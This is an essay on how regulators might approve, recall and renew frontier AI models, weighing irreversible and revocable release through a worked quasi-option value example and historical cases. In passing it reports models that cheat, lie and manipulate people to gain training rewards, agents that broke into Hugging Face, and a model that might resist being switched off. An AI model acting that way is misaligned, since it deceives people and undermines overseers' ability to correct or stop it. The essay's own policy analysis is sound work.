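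80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) sets out Christiano's reasons. Training rewards models for high scores, and they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks the July break-in at Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. He also expects AI to speed up AI research. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning.

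Christiano says he has no quantitative model of takeover and no comparable events to count. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A constant 4% a year would give about 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply that the risk rises to about 6% a year in the second and third years. Over two months, he also raised his probability that AI progress will keep accelerating, from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data he has little confidence in. An approval that depends on estimates like these should not last for years.

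A day after that lecture, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described a different future. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by capability. For example, AI may discover a drug quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

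The October results in mathematics fit both accounts, because a computer can check a proof. The two sides differ more on what happens next. If agents remain poor at open-ended research, the acceleration that Christiano expects may stall, but if they become good at it, the first effects will appear inside AI companies, which have fewer bottlenecks than hospitals. Slow adoption by institutions is also a weak defence against a system that breaks rules, because such a system can act without being adopted, as the agents that entered Hugging Face did.

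Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view of AI as normal technology and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon surpasses people. A regulator can instead look for a policy that works tolerably well whichever view is right. Flood and climate planners do this by testing each option against many plausible futures, although *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that such methods remain largely untested for frontier AI.

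### The value of being able to change a decision

Two papers explain why a reversible decision is worth more than an irreversible one. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. A planner who replaces each uncertain value with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner does not mind taking risks. Because the old forest cannot be restored once the road is built, keeping it lets the planner learn what it is worth before deciding whether to build.

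Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the gain from delaying an irreversible decision until more information arrives. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, this gain depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Delay brings no such gain if waiting provides no new information.

An invented example with two periods shows how this applies to a model. Making the model available yields a benefit of 10 in each period. There is a 10% chance that, after period one, everyone learns that keeping it available in period two will cause a loss of 150. The regulator has three options:

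- Irrevocable release, such as publishing the weights, is worth 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150, or 5.
- Waiting one period gives up the first 10. The regulator then releases the model only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9.
- Revocable release yields 10 in period one and keeps the model available in period two only if it is safe. It is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10, or 19.

A regulator that could only release the model irrevocably or ban it forever would release it, because release is worth 5 and a ban is worth zero. If it could also wait, it would wait, because waiting is worth 9. The quasi-option value is 4, the difference between the value of waiting and that of the better immediate commitment.

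The example assumes that the model does no harm in period one, that the truth about the model always emerges in time even if nobody uses it, and that a recall is immediate, complete and free. It also does not discount future benefits. Delay could do harm beyond the missed benefit, for instance if attackers exploit flaws that the model would have helped to repair. If that extra harm exceeds 4, irrevocable release becomes better than waiting.

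The ranking also changes if people can discover the danger only by using the model. A regulator that waited would know no more in period two than in period one. Releasing the model in period two would have an expected value of −5, so the regulator would never release it, and waiting would be worth nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish this "learning by doing" from "learning by waiting". Frontier AI involves both, since researchers can study a model before release, but some failures appear only when many people use it.

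Experts disagree about probabilities like the 10% chance, so the table below varies it and adds a case in which one recall in five fails. None of the probabilities is an estimate by Christiano or by Kapoor and his co-authors.

| Option | 1% chance of danger | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable release | 18.5 | 5 | −55 |
| Waiting one period | 9.9 | 9 | 5 |
| Revocable release, recall always works | 19.9 | 19 | 15 |
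| Revocable release, one recall in five fails | 19.6 | 16.2 | 1 |

If recall always works, revocable release is the best option in every column, so an optimist and a pessimist could both choose it without settling their disagreement. If one recall in five fails, the pessimist should wait. A larger loss lowers the recall failure rate above which waiting is better than revocable release. At a 10% chance of danger, that rate is about 71% for a loss of 150 and about 7% for a loss of 1,500.

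Recall is also least dependable against the danger that worries Christiano most, because a model that resisted human control might resist being switched off. A regulator should not assume that recall would fail at the same rate in that case as in ordinary drills.

The 1974 result is firmest for all-or-nothing choices. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) found that it also holds widely when a decision-maker can choose how much to commit, as a developer can by releasing a model in stages. They thought the exceptions were probably unimportant in practice. The size of the effect is less clear. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests which found that option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. The same could be true of AI, since nobody knows whether the loss should be 150 or 1,500.

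### Shorter approvals for decisions that someone can reverse

An assessor who looked only at period one of the example would value irrevocable and revocable release equally, at 10 each, because the difference appears in period two. An assessment of an irreversible act therefore needs to cover consequences for as long as they could plausibly last, which for published weights may be decades.

When an act is reversible, the assessor can concentrate on harms that might begin before the next review or during a recall. It still has to count all the consequences of those harms. An epidemic that starts in month five of a six-month approval could kill people for years, and switching off the model would not stop it.

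Few decisions are completely reversible or irreversible. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way. A more useful test, from *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, is how much the effects would fade if people stopped causing them, and how much people could undo them deliberately. By this test, a hosted model is easy to withdraw in its first month and harder once hospitals rely on it. The influence of an internal model that helped train its successor may be nearly as hard to undo as the publication of weights.

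A short approval therefore makes sense only if the regulator has recall power. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites three conditions under which a later choice has real option value: a credible right to make it, a limit on the possible loss, and a meaningful decision at the end. A credible right would mean legal authority to suspend the frontier model and a shutdown procedure that the developer has rehearsed. A cap on users or on the tools the model can use would help limit the loss. The final decision is meaningful only if the regulator could refuse approval after the review.

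Regulators could raise the cap as evidence accumulates. Koh and Sanguanmoo studied such an "adaptive speed limit", which restricts how fast a technology can grow and changes with new information. They proved that, in their model, it gives the best worst-case result, even if the company knows more than the regulator. It is also the only such rule that a regulator would still want to follow later without a binding commitment. Their model assumes that the regulator can see how widely the technology is used and enforce the limit, which is realistic for a hosted AI model but not for one with published weights.

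### Speed, memory and independence

Recall power is useful only to a regulator that can find a problem and decide what to do within days. A body that takes more than a year over each review, as the EPA does when it recertifies the Energy Department's nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, would be too slow. The Commerce Department acted quickly enough when it suspended Fable 5, but had no published criteria for doing so. To be fast enough, a regulator has to prepare, including by having testers who already know the model and agreed thresholds for suspending it.

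A regulator that makes irreversible decisions needs to be able to re-examine its reasoning years later. If it lets a developer publish model weights in 2027, someone in 2034 should be able to find out which assumptions the regulator relied on and check whether they still hold. That is hard for an institute that a minister can close without a vote, or whose experts leave for industry every two years. A legislature could give the regulator a statutory basis, a multi-year budget and a duty to keep its reasons on file.

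Elections also distort politicians' decisions about which models to allow. The benefits of a release arrive immediately, but the harm may come after the politicians who allowed it have left office. After an accident, politicians may refuse models that would do more good than harm. Governments faced a similar problem with interest rates, which they were tempted to cut before elections. Since 1997 the British government has set an inflation target and left the Bank of England to choose the interest rate to meet it.

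Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation in the 1970s and 1980s, though voters' dislike of inflation may have caused both. The comparison between central banks and an AI regulator is also incomplete because inflation figures come out every month, so the public can see when a central bank misses its target. An AI regulator might tolerate too much catastrophic risk for years without any visible sign. If ministers make it independent, they should also require it to publish its reasoning and submit to outside review.

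### Who watches the total risk

Even a careful regulator could approve too many models. Small risks add up across models, so the total risk could be more than the public would accept even if each model met the standard for approval. The models may also fail together if their developers use the same safeguards.

Company policies do little about risks that add up across many releases. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds these policies strong at controlling deployment within one organisation but weak at adapting across the field. A national regulator that approves each release would be better placed to assess the combined risk, but it might be reluctant to conclude that its own approvals had together created too much danger.

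Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound, but many banks held similar mortgage securities and got into trouble at the same time. Britain later created a Financial Policy Committee to watch the whole financial system, while a different part of the Bank of England supervises individual banks. The committee can require banks to build up extra capital in good times, and it released that requirement in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic. Nobody can tell how banks would have fared without this arrangement, so it is better evidence that the design is workable than that it prevents crises.

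A similar committee for AI could set a limit on total risk and tell the release regulator to slow approvals when the limit was near. It would need the right to see every assessment, but not its own testing laboratory. Since nobody can measure the total risk directly, the committee would have to track near misses, shared safeguards and how quickly published models catch up with hosted ones. The division of roles at Yucca Mountain shows that separating a standard from its application can take years, which is a good reason to keep the committee small and close to the testers. There is a strong case for giving someone this job, but a weaker one for creating a new agency to do it.

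### Impossible proof and routine renewal

The consequence horizon determines which harms count, and the regulator can decide separately how strong the evidence must be. Developers could object that a long horizon amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove a model's weights will cause no disaster for 50 years, but the regulator does not need certainty to allow release. In the example, irrevocable release is better than waiting if the chance of danger is below about 7%.

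The objection is harder to answer for larger harms. At a loss of 1,500, the threshold falls to about 0.7%, and few developers could show convincingly that a very capable model was below it. The regulator might then have to refuse publication and allow only hosted access, which would hinder researchers and small companies that need to run and modify models themselves.

Short approvals have the opposite weakness, because people may renew them without much thought. Sunset clauses, which end a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it, give some evidence of this. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. At the first review, MPs had 90 minutes and could only keep all the powers or end them all. They voted to keep them then and at both later reviews, although ministers dropped some powers during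 that time.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers. It later made 14 of them permanent and repeatedly extended the other two. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was using one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline had accomplished little until new information appeared, but then it forced Congress to make a decision it could otherwise have put off.

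Texas gives its reviews more staff and more time. Since 1977 a commission has examined most state agencies about every 12 years, and an agency closes unless legislators vote to keep it. Legislators have abolished around 40 agencies outright and changed many more. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that a renewal date works better when someone gathers fresh evidence beforehand and can recommend changes. Approval of a frontier model should lapse unless it is renewed, and the assessor should have to use at least one kind of evidence that the last review did not.

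### Acting too early or too late

A regulator set up now might lock in poor rules. The 40-year term for American reactor licences, which Congress chose in 1954 for financial reasons, still shapes nuclear regulation. A threshold based on training compute could likewise stay in force for decades after it stopped identifying dangerous models. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends revising policy repeatedly, because no single forecast of progress to 2030 is reliable enough to base it on.

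Sunset clauses can help when applied to technical thresholds, which should expire after a year or two so that someone has to justify them again. The duty to report incidents and the power to recall a model should not expire with them, because people may still be using the model. Closing the whole regulator on a fixed date would drive away the experts it needs and give companies a reason to delay until it closed.

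Waiting for better evidence has its own danger. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive. Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and scientists warned about the health risks within a few years. But refineries and engines came to depend on it, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

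*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how the dilemma could arise with AI. In the paper's model, a regulator caps the monthly chance of catastrophe and limits delay to 12 months so that a rival cannot catch up. Without more safety research, the most advanced system's risk would be about 57 times the monthly cap. Even if a lab put all its computing power into safety research, it would need about 17 months to close that gap. A pause that begins after the lab has exceeded the cap cannot undo the risk people have already faced. The numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the timing problem but don't predict a date.

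Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct, which means keeping the technology flexible, looking hard for errors and making them easy to fix. This is close to the case for revocable release, but it requires someone to build the means of correction before they are needed. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later if they must. Slowing down would delay benefits and could let less careful rivals catch up. A pause would also not remove the risks from models already in use.

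Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to protecting the status quo for its own sake. Resilience still helps when a model has been published and nobody can recall it, though it offers less protection against a takeover.

Recall drills, incident reports and better defences would be useful under either forecast. The timetable matters more if Christiano is right. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is half of the three years he is worried about. A legislature that wanted to allow for both possibilities could start reporting and recall duties at once and give the regulator longer to write the detailed standards.
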